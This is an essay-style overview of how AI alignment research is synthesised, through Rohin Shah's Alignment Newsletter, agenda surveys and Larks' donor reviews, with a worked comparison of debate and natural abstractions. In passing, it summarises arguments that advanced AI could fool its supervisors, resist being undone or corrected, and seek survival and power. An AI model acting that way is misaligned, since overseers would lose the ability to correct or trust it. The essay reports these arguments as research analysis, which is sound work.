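# Newsletters, literature reviews and agenda surveys in AI alignment research

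## What these syntheses are, and how to tell a comparison from a list

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, including systems more capable than people. Researchers work at AI companies, universities, charities and government institutes, or independently, and they publish on web forums as readily as in journals. Since 2016, a handful of them have tried to bring together the work of others in newsletters, yearly reviews, surveys and comparisons of rival proposals.

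Synthesising alignment research is harder than summarising a settled science, because alignment researchers do not agree on what the problem is. A framework is a group's view of what the alignment problem is, what would count as solving it and which work matters. A research agenda is a narrower line of work by one or more groups with a common method or aim. One framework can include several agendas, and the same agenda can seem central in one framework and nearly pointless in another.

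In the most common kind of alignment work, AI companies adjust a language model's training until it gives the sort of answers they want. Anthropic, for instance, trained one to be helpful, honest and harmless. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) covers some two dozen groups and approaches, and includes Thomas's opinion that this kind of work misses what he sees as the core problems. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) lists what one would have to assume for the work to be enough, including that progress is smooth, that the relevant capabilities are harder to reach than alignment, that training does not produce a system with an objective of its own, and that the model learns roughly human concepts. People who disagree about these assumptions can agree on an experiment's results and still disagree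 about whether it was worth running.

Thomas and Eli attribute much of the difference between approaches to disagreement about how hard alignment is and whether people should solve it directly or build AI that will help them solve it. Both questions concern future systems, so experiments on present systems bear on them only through further assumptions, on which the frameworks also differ.

### A field without a ratchet

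The *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* appeared in November 2023. Its lead author, Gavin, had entered the field about five years earlier, when people warned him that it was pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it had no shared problems or methods. He came to agree, and wrote that "the live agendas have changed completely" since then. He objected more to the lack of any record of this change than to the change itself. The field had "nearly no ratchet", he wrote, meaning that there was little to stop it slipping back. It had no common knowledge of what everyone was doing and why, which ideas people had abandoned or renamed, or how the ideas related to one another.

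Two entries show what he meant. In 2022 Thomas and Eli described Redwood Research, a small non-profit, as training a language model to write stories in which nobody gets hurt, to practise making AI extremely reliable. A little over a year later Gavin mentioned Redwood's "defunct harmlessness finetunes" in an entry on something else, and listed Redwood under new agendas. In the 2022 survey, Ought had ten employees and wanted to supervise an AI's reasoning rather than its results. By 2023 it had gone through what Gavin could only describe as "a pivot/spinoff of some sort", though he was better placed than almost anyone to know.

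"Completely" goes too far, though. In his own review, researchers at CHAI, a Berkeley centre founded in 2016, are still working on reward learning, which means getting an AI to work out what people want. The surveys themselves have the same problem he describes. Thomas and Eli opened by saying that there was no good source on who was doing what, then named six earlier overviews. A year later, Gavin found that most of the existing overviews were too old to use.

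### Five kinds of synthesis

The oldest kind is the review for donors. From 2016 to 2021, the pseudonymous writer Larks reviewed each year's alignment papers and compared the organisations behind them. From 2018 to 2022, Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarised new work as it appeared and added an opinion. LessWrong, a forum where much alignment writing first appears, has held an annual review since the end of 2019, in which users look back at posts and vote on them a year or so later. The results for 2022 posts came out in February 2024.

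Comparisons of proposals date from 2020, when the researcher Evan Hubinger described eleven plans for building safe advanced AI and assessed each on the same questions. Agenda surveys, which try to cover everybody, began in 2022 with one by Thomas and Eli, and the shallow reviews have made them yearly since 2023.

### The five-step test

All of these syntheses cover several agendas, but they differ in how far their writers go in comparing them. The test below is a way to measure that, though none of the writers set out to pass it.

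1. Listing: the writer names each agenda and describes it.
2. Sorting: the writer puts every agenda into one taxonomy, a scheme of categories.
3. Common criteria: the writer asks the same questions of every entry and gives the answers, blanks included.
4. Cruxes: the writer names a claim on which two positions disagree and whose settlement would change at least one of them, or a prediction on which they conflict.
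5. Verdict: the writer concludes that one agenda deserves more belief or money than another, and somebody changes a view or a budget as a result.

A catalogue lists or sorts frameworks or agendas without testing them against each other. A comparison applies the same question to several frameworks and states where the answers conflict, so it needs both common criteria and cruxes. A table of common criteria is still a catalogue if readers have to find the conflicts themselves.

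Writers often skip steps. Thomas and Eli give an opinion on nearly every group, which is a kind of verdict, without asking the same questions about each. These opinions may well be right, but a reader who disagrees often cannot tell which belief to dispute. The verdict is also the only step that nobody can check from the page alone, because it depends on what readers did afterwards.

### Debate and natural abstractions, step by step

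Two agendas from different frameworks make a fair trial.

People train AI systems by rewarding good answers, but they cannot do this reliably once they can no longer tell which answers are good. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way around this problem. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards the one the judge believes. The method assumes that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

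People in very different societies all end up with concepts like "tree", "chair" and "person". The natural abstractions hypothesis, whose main proponent is the researcher John Wentworth, is that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will too. If so, engineers could find the concept of a person already inside an AI system and point to it, without having to define it exactly. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize part of this. They consider two agents that each learn a statistical model of the same environment, and ask when one agent can be sure that its internal variables are a function of the other's. They prove that such a function must exist under certain conditions, and that the result still holds when those conditions are met with small errors.

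A list that covers debate and natural abstractions has to say what each agenda is, who works on it and what has come out lately. Arb Research's review does this. It lists six outputs for debate in 2025 and ten for natural abstractions, with between one and ten full-time researchers on the latter. That is enough to show that both agendas are active and whom to contact. Even a list can go wrong, though. The review also gives each agenda a theory of change, the steps by which its proponents expect to reduce risk. The one for debate is word for word what Gavin published in 2023 for DeepMind's whole scalable alignment team, and it does not mention debating.

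Sorting puts debate under "Make AI solve it" and natural abstractions under "Theory", in a subsection on ontology identification (working out what concepts an AI uses to represent the world). This is informative, since debate is a plan for getting help from AI and natural abstractions is a piece of theory that might support many plans. The categories overlap, with four of the papers under debate also appearing in another category, but the larger problem is that someone working on debate has no reason to open the theory section.

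Common criteria make the two easier to compare. Arb Research marks most agendas with the problems they address, taken from a shared list, and both of these carry the mark "Superintelligence can fool human supervisors". According to a note on the website that accompanies the review, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), each problem on the list is a core challenge in one view of the field, the "orthodox" one. The criteria therefore come from one framework, and people who don't share it are assessed on questions they may not think are the right ones. A mark also records only what an agenda aims to address. It would be better to ask what has to be true for each agenda to work, and what anyone has measured.

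Debate has to make the judge right more often than the judge would be without it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the earlier experiments. When debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, debate could beat "consultancy", in which a single AI argues its case, because the debaters brought out the relevant passages. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic, with a weak judge and strong debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges did better with debate, and the best arrangement, a weighted vote among several of them, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Weaker AI judges gained nothing comparable in most settings and sometimes got worse, and adding more of them did not help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges* reports that debate does help weak judges, but it tested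 only domains where somebody can check the answer by other means.

The idea of natural abstractions requires different learners to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell think there is ample everyday evidence that they do, among people, between people and AI, and between AI systems. Measurements of internal similarity between language models give weaker support than one might expect. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), models with random, untrained weights scored as more similar than trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture. The similarity that remained after training was mostly in how models take in text, and did not extend to how they reason about it. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected such measures for model size and found that evidence for overall convergence shrank substantially,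 while agreement about which items lie near which others persisted. These results don't directly test Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, because a similarity score does not provide a translation between concepts.

Naming the crux of a disagreement takes more than listing the evidence on each side. The best available attempt comes from one of the parties. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) looks for a "delta", a small local difference in belief that explains most of the other differences once its consequences are worked out across a person's worldview. He guesses that Christiano thinks checking a solution is generally easy, while he himself does not. As evidence, he says that any object in his house, if he researched it properly, would usually turn out to be worse than it needed to be in ways he had not noticed when he bought it. Handing alignment work to AI makes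 sense if checking is easy, but if checking is hard, the AI's work will be bad in ways nobody thinks to look for.

This is the crux only if Christiano holds the view, and Wentworth says he is not trying to state it as Christiano would. A commenter objected that the usual claim is relative, meaning that checking something of a given complexity is easier than producing it. Flaws in a water bottle count against that claim only if designing a better bottle is easier than finding what is wrong with this one. Wentworth's stronger reply is that he could not check an AI's proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values, because he does not understand those values well enough to tell a right assumption from a wrong one.

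The post discusses delegation in general, and another commenter connected it to debate. This commenter pointed out that the closest observable thing to AI systems debating alignment is people debating alignment, who rarely reach agreement. Presumably both men can see that, so their real disagreement may be over whether far more capable debaters would do better.

The choice between the two agendas probably depends on whether a judge can recognize a decisive flaw when an opponent points it out. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing the flaw is useless otherwise. If judges usually can recognize it, debate may work without anyone understanding the concepts inside the machine. If they usually cannot, somebody has to understand those concepts first, and work on natural abstractions becomes urgent. That work would still not be safe to rely on, because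 two AI systems could share a concept for which people have no adequate description, a possibility that *Xeno-Interpretability* raises. Keeping the judge fixed while making the debaters stronger could provide evidence against one side. A supporter of debate should expect the judge's accuracy on hard questions to hold or rise, while someone with Wentworth's view should expect it to stall.

A verdict has to commit someone to a course of action. Given the evidence up to October 2026, a defensible verdict would be narrow. It would recommend funding more debate experiments with human judges and holding off on training schemes in which a weaker model does the judging, except where answers can be checked independently. This would count as a verdict under the test only if a funder or laboratory had been planning otherwise. The evidence on natural abstractions supports less, because the theorem gives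 conditions that guarantee translation but it is still unknown whether trained networks meet them.

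## The Alignment Newsletter: choosing papers, summarising them and adding an opinion

Rohin Shah sent the first public issue of the Alignment Newsletter on 9 April 2018, to himself and one test recipient. He was then a doctoral student at CHAI in Berkeley. By May 2022 he was at DeepMind and still writing most of the content, according to the newsletter's reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

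The idea came from a CHAI seminar, where someone suggested that members take turns finding and sharing new papers. Shah was already doing this for himself, so he offered to do it for everyone, as he explains in his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). He tested the format inside CHAI for a little under two months before sharing it outside the group. By the fourth internal issue he found he could not summarise everything he linked to, and from then on he included some links without summaries.

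### Issue 94, from start to finish

Issue 94 of the Alignment Newsletter, from the spring of 2020, is a typical example of the mature format.

In 2019 Shah said that he found papers through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and a website for sifting new preprints. By then Twitter had begun to show him whatever was controversial, and the preprint site, his main source of academic work, was "basically not working any more". So recommendation software he did not control filtered the literature before he chose from it.

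Shah entered everything he kept in a spreadsheet, which he had built before the first public issue. He told readers to think of him as the person who maintains a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and happens to send out a list of changes every week. A script turned the new rows into an email. It stopped with an error if a row had an opinion but no summary, and it turned references to earlier entries into links. Readers could search the spreadsheet for a paper to decide whether to read it, or go through a category when they needed a literature review. Shah searched it himself a couple of times a week, often to look up his earlier opinion of something.

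Each issue opened with highlights, which he later described as the work that seemed good for researchers to know about. The highlight in issue 94 is John Wentworth's post "Alignment as Translation". The rest of the issue has headings such as "Learning human intent", "Handling groups of agents" and "Forecasting", and ends with progress in AI that has no direct link to alignment.

Seven of the summaries come with an opinion, in a separate paragraph that starts with the name of the person giving it. One summary describes a competition to train an agent to find a diamond in Minecraft with limited computing power and a limited set of human demonstrations. No team succeeded, though one got as far as an iron pickaxe, the last milestone before the diamond. In his opinion paragraph, Shah writes that he was surprised that teams using only reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards)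 placed at all, and notes that the best of them scored 8.25 points, against 42.41 for a team that only imitated people. A contributor named Zach summarised a paper on imitation learning and noted that it had no ablation, which means removing parts of a method to see which ones matter.

Most of the opinions are this size. They help a reader judge how seriously to take a result, and they rarely concern competing views of alignment.

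### What an issue cost

Each issue took Shah about 15 hours, and he estimated that the first year took 700 to 800. He counted only 300 to 400 of those hours as extra, because he would have read and summarised many of the papers anyway. The extra time had grown from four or five hours a week to between eight and ten, because he no longer wanted to read so many papers for his own benefit. Even 300 to 400 hours was about as much time as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the resulting papers and talks.

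Richard Ngo started writing summaries in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards to cover robustness and uncertainty. Together they spent two to five hours on each issue, but Shah's own hours did not fall because the summaries were getting longer. In the summer of 2019 he could manage an issue only every fortnight, and he advertised for help. That September, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced eight active summarisers, a formal application process and the option of payment. Georg Arndt took over as publisher.

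The newsletter went back to being weekly, and Shah found the new people easier to train than he had expected. But by April 2021, more than half of the nine people who could contribute had stopped writing summaries, and the rest wrote only now and then. He decided against recruiting again because the newsletter had become one about his own views, and he did not need many other writers for that.

That made the newsletter less useful to anyone hoping to see frameworks compared. In 2019 a reader had suggested that two contributors write different opinions on the same paper, which would have shown a disagreement without one person having to represent both sides. This was hardly practical once Shah was writing nearly everything.

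### Advertisements and explanations

In 2021 Shah distinguished two kinds of summary. An advertisement gives the problem and the results, so that readers can decide whether to read the paper. An explanation also gives the key insight behind the results, explains the jargon and adds examples, so that readers can learn the paper's ideas without opening it. He had started with advertisements and moved towards explanations. He sometimes devoted a whole issue to one topic.

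The entry in issue 94 on the team that came third in the Minecraft competition names the techniques the team combined and refers readers to the paper for details, so it is close to a pure advertisement. The last issue explains one of its highlights, a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues on how to use a fixed amount of computing power when training a language model. The issue's text appears in the episode notes of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, the audio edition that Robert Miles recorded.

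Shah uses C for the computing budget, N for the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D for the amount of training data. He assumes that the best N grows as Cᵃ and the best D as Cᵇ. The computing power needed is proportional to N times D, so a and b must add up to 1, and the problem is to find a. In the method Shah liked best, the researchers fixed a budget, trained models with different splits between N and D, and fitted a parabola to their final errors, whose lowest point gave the best split. Repeating this for several budgets gave a = 0.49. Their other two methods gave 0.5 and 0.46.

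If a is 0.5, then with ten times the computing power, the model should be 3.2 times larger and trained on 3.2 times the data. An earlier paper put a at 0.74, which would mean a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times the data. Readers who follow this calculation learn the main result and why it holds.

In the opinion below the summary, Shah considers how the result should change forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive. Someone who extrapolates from recent progress should expect it sooner, because the same budget now buys a better model. Someone who starts from an estimate of how large a model would have to be should expect it later if they change only the figure that the paper bears on, because training a model of that size takes more computing power than people had thought. But Shah doubts that they should change only that figure, since the size estimate might also need to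 change.

Explanations took up space, so each issue covered less. This made the choice of papers more important at a time when Shah was becoming more selective.

### Why the opinions mattered, and what Shah left out of them

Shah thought that the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He argued that many papers are written to impress, and that even honest ones come from people who believe their idea is important. A researcher who did not do the work can correct for this. He suspected that opinions also explained the success of Import AI and ChinAI, two other newsletters that include a lot of them. He regretted not studying Import AI before he started, because it would have saved him a couple of months of working out that opinions were worth including.

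By this reasoning an opinion is least useful when its writer is an interested party, and Shah admitted that he had no good solution for his own posts. In issue 94 he comments on a set of interviews that included one with him, and says he prefers the framing in a paper of his own to the one in the post he is summarising. The last issue is largely about papers from DeepMind, his employer at the time. He was open about all of this, and a note in the later issues said that the views were his own, but in these cases readers still didn't get the outsider's view that made the opinions valuable.

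He also made a rule at the start not to strongly criticise any particular piece of work. He expected that about nine times in ten, talking to the authors would improve his view of something he had disliked. He did not want to alienate people, and he worried that a newsletter that most of the field read could spread his mistakes. He wrote his strong criticisms in the spreadsheet instead, and the script put them in a version of the newsletter that only CHAI received.

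Shah acknowledged that disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes progress, but he thought it could happen elsewhere, on the Alignment Forum (a site for technical discussion of alignment), in emails and in person. That is a reasonable view of what a newsletter is for, but it means that the public spreadsheet, the part people can still consult, leaves out the strongest objections. This is probably the most important fact about the newsletter as a synthesis of the field.

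Shah did some of this comparison elsewhere. In August 2019 he and Ben Cottier published a map of the disputed hypotheses in alignment and how they depend on one another, which CHAI announced in *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019). The newsletter could not start from the disagreements in this way, because it had to work from whatever had come out that week.

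### How selection narrowed the picture

Shah wanted the spreadsheet to be a fairly complete database of work on AI safety, but in 2019 he listed the reasons it was not. It had nothing from before 2018. It also lacked much good work in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means to be an agent with beliefs and goals, because he found that work hard to understand. For example, the agent foundations section of issue 94 contains only a post by Jessica Taylor on logical counterfactuals, with no summary or opinion.

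This gap affects some frameworks more than others. People who think that nobody can align a powerful AI without first understanding agency see agent foundations as the centre of the field, but someone who knew the field only through the newsletter would have met agent foundations mostly as a list of titles. When a reader asked for a yearly summary, Shah suggested using the annual literature review instead and looking up the papers in his spreadsheet, partly because the review might include agent foundations work that he had missed.

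The gap narrowed later, when Shah devoted an entire issue of the newsletter to Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment. Another issue contrasts formal accounts that put the agent at the centre with those that treat it as one part of the world.

Shah's views on alignment settled soon after the newsletter's first anniversary. Before that, he said, they had changed wildly every couple of months. In April 2021 he told readers that he now chose articles partly by how much they agreed with his understanding of alignment, and that other researchers would pick quite a different set. In issue 149 of the Alignment Newsletter he described his editorial decisions in more detail, because readers had pointed out that his policy had drifted, but he declined to commit to the policy he described.

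He also told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work, even if they trusted his judgement completely, because he was often wrong about how important a paper was by his own standards. He did not choose papers by importance alone, either. Steady progress on a known problem, such as training AI on human feedback, might matter a great deal to the world but contain nothing that other researchers needed to hear about.

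Shah also chose which parts of a paper to cover in the Alignment Newsletter. When a large group of academics published a report of more than 150 pages on foundation models, the big general-purpose models behind most current AI products, he summarised part of the introduction and noted points that interested him, page by page. He said that much of the rest was not relevant to alignment, though many of the academics would presumably have disagreed with him about which parts were relevant.

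Leaving out papers because the editor disagrees with their assumptions weakens a synthesis more than leaving out papers he finds difficult. Readers who know that Shah found agent foundations difficult can read about it elsewhere. They will have a much harder time correcting for missing papers whose importance depends on a view he did not share, because nothing in the newsletter shows that those papers exist. By his own account, the newsletter was a worse overview of the field in 2021 than it had been in 2019.

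### Three opinions under the five-step test

Every issue lists and sorts papers. The later steps of the test depend on the opinions, a few of which compare one framework with another.

In "Alignment as Translation", Wentworth imagines AI systems that come ever closer to knowing everything. The limit on what people could do with technology would then be the interface, meaning the way they specify what they want, rather than knowledge. An AI might model the world in an alien way, perhaps as a detailed low-level simulation, so its concepts may not match people's. On this view, the central problem of alignment is to translate between the two sets of concepts without losing meaning. Wentworth considers several approaches and finds that they only reduce the amount of translation needed, because each relies on somebody having already got a first translation right.

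Shah liked this view but doubted that translation was the central problem. To him, the important point seemed to be that the AI is optimising for something. If bad translation were the main danger, he would start with an undo button or an off switch, but he thought optimisation ruled these solutions out. He doesn't explain why, but presumably a system pursuing a goal has reason to stop anyone from undoing its work.

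This comes close to naming a crux. Shah says what he would do if Wentworth were right, which he rarely does in his opinions, and links to a longer discussion. But Wentworth has a reply that the entry does not consider. An undo button only helps if somebody notices that something has gone wrong, and people may not notice if the AI's plans rest on concepts they lack. The argument then returns to whether checking is easy, the point on which Wentworth later said he and Paul Christiano disagree. The entry uses no common criteria and gives no verdict beyond "central" or "not central".

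The same issue has a more typical case. Jesse Clifton considers two parties who each build a learning agent to act for them. Clifton argues that even if the parties agree on a fair measure of their joint welfare and let their agents punish departures from it, things can still go very badly, because the agents may settle on incompatible strategies or start from different beliefs. Shah agrees that these problems are hard, but prefers to say that the best thing to do depends on who your partner is, and you may be wrong about that. The remark is useful, but it contains no crux, because no fact about the world would show that one framing is right and the other wrong.

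Issue 171, from January 2022, gets furthest. It covers a long exchange between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for his pessimism about AI. Shah reduces Yudkowsky's case to four steps:

1. People will keep improving AI until it either destroys the world or makes possible a "pivotal act", some drastic step that stops anyone else from destroying it.
2. Both outcomes need plans with very large effects, and such plans come from systems that predict consequences and look for ways round obstacles.
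3. Training selects systems for impressive results and leaves their goals unconstrained, and most goals give a system reason to survive and gain power.
4. None of the methods that people have proposed prevents this.

Ngo's answers include using AI too weak to destroy the world, for instance to do better alignment research, and building systems that state plans but never carry them out. Yudkowsky replies that an AI good enough to make a real difference in alignment research is almost certainly dangerous already. He adds that the plan itself is the danger, since people could carry it out without understanding it.

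Shah then explains why he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, though he agrees that this kind of planning is the frightening part. He thinks measures like Ngo's may keep AI safe until it is capable enough to help end the danger. He also thinks the planning may turn out to have a good enough goal without much effort, and he expects some cooperation to avoid the riskiest projects. He wishes Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent more time on whether AI that is not dangerous can do better alignment research, which he calls a major crux. He thinks he and Yudkowsky differ on this because he expects the rules of thumb inside AI systems to deepen gradually, while Yudkowsky expects a sharper change into something that plans.

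This satisfies the fourth step of the test. Shah names a claim, says which of his own beliefs depends on it, and explains how the two men differ in what they expect to see as AI improves. He does not say which research deserves more money.

In the same issue he covers a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano about whether AI progress will come in jumps. He thought the two were mostly talking past each other, so he left out their attempts to answer one another and gave two lists of ideas, one for jumps and one against. One idea for jumps is that a machine with 19 of its 20 parts may do nothing useful until the last part is added. One against is that when many people are working hard to improve some measure, it tends to rise smoothly. The lists are clear, and probably more useful than a transcript, but readers have to work out for themselves where the two sides conflict. Elsewhere in the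 issue he wrote a comparison instead, mainly because the people he was summarising there had already engaged with each other.

The LessWrong page *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018) collects the issues and shows how many comments each one received there. Issue 171 got one and issue 94 got none. Issue 80, about why AI might turn out safe without special effort from people worried about the long-term future, got 95.

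### The review of 2018 and 2019

At the beginning of 2020 Shah tried a different form with his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. It draws on perhaps 500 articles and links to more than 300 of them in about 8,300 words, which is fewer than thirty words for each linked article. He left out almost all work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), several other areas he had not followed, and most papers whose contribution was a better score on some measure.

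He organised it by ideas, treating the articles as points in a network and ordering them to bring out the connections he found most striking. He warned that the order did not reflect importance. By default he tried to describe each argument in a way its author would accept, and he put his own opinions in italics. He left out most author and organisation names so that readers would judge the arguments without knowing whom they were supposed to trust.

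The best part links two research agendas, debate (described in the previous section) and iterated amplification. Iterated amplification alternates between two steps. First, a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones and has AI assistants answer them, which gives better answers but is slow. Then training produces a new assistant that gives answers of that quality quickly, and the process repeats with the new assistant.

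Shah points out that amplification and debate both aim at the answer an enormous tree of people would reach if each person worked for a limited time on a small piece of the question. Amplification checks individual points in the tree. In debate, the two sides follow the most disputed branch, so the judge checks a single path from top to bottom. Both methods therefore depend on the factored cognition hypothesis that such a tree can do any task as well as one likes. Sceptics say that hard problems need one mind that holds a great deal of context, or flashes of insight that nobody can break into parts. The reply is that people in the tree may use a rule of thumb simply because it works, even if it came from someone else's insight.

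Shah concludes that debate and amplification will probably either both work or both fail. If he is right, funding both spreads the risk less than it might seem. His conclusion applies to the ambitious version of debate, which is meant to work on any question, however hard. Experiments like those in the previous section, in which a judge does somewhat better with debaters than without them, test something weaker.

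The review also shows two frameworks using the same word differently. "Corrigible" roughly describes an AI that lets people correct it and shut it down. Shah uses it for an AI that broadly tries to keep people in control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, uses it much more strictly. Shah guesses that MIRI wants the same behaviour but wants it to follow from a simple change to the AI's goals. People could easily argue about whether corrigibility is achievable without noticing that they mean different things.

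He also states what he thinks the whole field agrees on. AI systems more capable than people would not have to treat people well, just as people do not have to treat gorillas well. Anyone who builds such systems should have a good technical reason to expect that they will treat people well, and nobody currently has one. Such a statement is rare in surveys, and it helps readers find the cruxes because anything beyond it is open to dispute.

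Judged by this test, the review sorts well, identifies at least one important crux and gives no overall verdict, but it does not apply the same questions to every agenda. Leaving out names also has a drawback. Each framework is held by a group of people, and a reader told only that "critics" reject an argument cannot find out what else those critics believe, or whether they are the same critics mentioned three paragraphs earlier.

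The Future of Life Institute's podcast then used the review as the basis for a conversation, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, in which the host, Perry, takes Shah and another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, through the same topics. Shah announced it in his newsletter with the words "Buck and I discuss/argue about AI Alignment". Unlike the written review, the conversation included a second person who could argue back.

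### Issue 173 and the digests that came after

The newsletter stopped for more than five months after issue 171. When issue 172 came out in July 2022, Shah apologised, saying that he had been very busy but was also a bit tired of writing it and had lacked motivation. He meant to carry on but could not promise to publish every week. Issue 172 was mostly prizes and job advertisements. Issue 173 followed about two weeks later with full summaries again, and both the podcast and the LessWrong list end there. Shah's explanation was for the earlier gap, so it only suggests why he later stopped for good. In 2019 he had written that stopping and starting is bad for a project like this, and had promised three months' notice if he ever decided to end it.

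The spreadsheet remained available after the emails stopped. Ozzie Gooen's AI Safety Papers app made its summaries easier to search but did not add new ones automatically.

Other people were already writing digests, or soon started. *Newsletters* (Multicore and Shah, 2020), a LessWrong page that collects them, includes the ML Safety Newsletter, whose two writers include Hendrycks, who once summarised robustness papers for Shah. The newsletter's eighth issue covers the inner workings of neural networks, the use of law to guide AI, and what happens when larger systems exploit a flawed measure of success. The page also lists Quintin Pope's roundup of alignment papers, which began as a weekly and by its fourth edition had a single theme, inductive biases, the tendencies that make training favour some solutions over others. A theme puts papers on the same question next to each other, which Shah's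 weekly format could do only when they happened to come out at about the same time.

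## Reviews for donors: judging organisations by their output and budget

From 2016 to 2021, the pseudonymous writer Larks published a yearly evaluation of AI safety organisations for donors. By 2018 it was titled *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. Larks read what each organisation had produced that year, compared it with what the organisation had spent, and decided where to donate. Shah, by contrast, told his readers not to treat his newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work.

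Larks compared the reviews to GiveWell's evaluations of global health charities for donors and to a securities analyst's studies of companies for investors. The second comparison explains more of the method, since Larks worked in finance. An outside analyst works from public accounts and results, and Larks likewise used mostly published papers, plus a few emailed questions about money and staff. Larks argued that relying on inside information would favour people the reviewer knows socially, and that readers could not check it. New organisations did badly because they had no results yet. Larks accepted this and thought that people who knew the founders should fund a new group first, with strangers coming in later, as when a startup goes public.

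Both analogies break down because alignment research has neither a common unit of impact nor a market price. GiveWell can compare very different health programmes by how many deaths they prevent, and an analyst eventually finds out what the shares are worth. Larks admitted in the 2018 edition, and in at least one other, to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". Larks instead used personal judgement to weigh each organisation's productivity against its resources.

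### What counted as output

Larks counted mainly papers, partly because they are easier to measure than outreach and partly because of a theory of how the field succeeds. In this theory, researchers attract new people by identifying interesting problems, attract more through the prestige of solving some of them, and then repeat the process. Larks thought that lobbying for regulation would turn AI researchers against safety work, and that taking the issue to the general public probably did more harm than good.

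Output was a less neutral measure than it sounds, because an organisation that hoped to reduce risk by advising governments could do what it set out to do and get little credit.

In an early edition, *2017 ai risk literature review and charity*, Larks also asked whether AI researchers with no interest in safety would have written each paper anyway. This question helped MIRI, because few others were doing its kind of mathematical work on agents. Larks called that work a "long-shot bet" on MIRI's view of the strategic landscape, and thought MIRI was basically irreplaceable if that view was correct. A donor could not estimate how likely that was by counting papers or dollars.

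### Choosing between MIRI and CHAI in 2018

Larks explained the choice between frameworks most clearly in the 2018 edition. Some people expect advanced AI to grow out of present machine learning, so they try to make present systems safer, which lets them test their ideas. Others reason directly about superintelligent AI because they think ordinary research will not solve its problems. Larks told donors who held the first view to lean towards CHAI and those who held the second to lean towards MIRI, particularly its agent foundations work, but added, "I am not sure how to relatively value these two things."

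Larks still had to choose, and gave to CHAI after many years of giving to MIRI. MIRI had just announced that it would keep most of its results internal by default, and it had published almost nothing that year. Larks found this hard to deal with because donors who pay people for saying that their work is vital and secret will end up paying charlatans, but donors who refuse give researchers a reason to publish dangerous results for the money. Large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small ones, but if MIRI was doing this, it had not told Larks.

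Larks also pointed to MIRI's large budget and reserves, which is a weaker reason. These reviews usually measured need by runway, the number of years an organisation could operate on its cash and promised grants. MIRI reported about 1.5 years of runway on a budget of $4.8 million, while Larks put CHAI at about two years on a budget of $3 million, so MIRI would have run out first. The deciding factor seems to have been that Larks could read CHAI's papers and was impressed by their quality and number.

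In December 2020, MIRI announced that the research projects it had launched in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding them down. Larks had never given MIRI much credit for these projects and saw no need to change opinion. This somewhat supports refusing to fund research that donors cannot see, though one failure is weak evidence that the projects were a bad bet when MIRI started them.

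The method worked better for comparing two organisations of the same kind. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) both wrote mainly about strategy, across a range of possible catastrophes. GCRI had a far smaller budget, and Larks was not sure that it had produced less than CSER, so GCRI got a donation too. A donor can learn from that comparison without first deciding what the alignment problem is.

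### The 2021 edition

The last edition covers work from December 2020 to the end of November 2021 and about thirty organisations, including funders and a careers charity. It describes more than a hundred papers and posts, each in its own paragraph, and gives most of them an informal tag such as "Interpretability" or "ValueLearning". Larks advised against reading it from start to finish. A typical entry names the organisation's founders and the people who have left, describes its research, and ends with its spending, plans and cash, and whether it wants donations.

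The descriptions are short but often explain how a result works. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for example, modelled an AI whose objective includes only some of the things people care about. Because resources are limited, the AI can get more of those things by taking resources from the others, which it ends up sacrificing. Larks added that the usual remedies, such as limiting the AI's overall impact or having people keep supplying new objectives, require someone to know what the missing things are.

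Larks was also readier than Shah to criticise in public. Andrew Critch had described futures in which AI companies compete until humanity dies out, even though each company's AI is otherwise aligned. Larks replied that competition fierce enough to make every firm as efficient as possible is normally very good for customers, and that firms under that much pressure could not afford to fortify themselves against people or antagonise them. The best version of Critch's argument that Larks could construct was that the firms exploit insecure property rights. In that case, Larks suggested, the answer might be something like a carbon tax. This comes close to identifying a crux, which is whether competition would still hurt people if their property were secure. Larks did not pursue the question, and the criticism had no visible effect on where donations went.

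Larks thought the field produced a lot of poor work and that silence about it wasted people's time. Several times, Larks had learned only by chance that someone had a persuasive case against a paper Larks respected. Larks still mostly followed the custom of ignoring poor work, so readers cannot tell whether Larks thought a missing paper was bad or did not have time to cover it.

The entries on MIRI and CHAI show how little the figures settle.

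| | MIRI | CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2021 | about $7.5 million | $1.25 million |
| Planned spending in 2022 | about $6 million | about $1.75 million |
| Cash and pledges | about $30 million | about $11 million |
| Runway | about 5.2 years | about 6.2 years |
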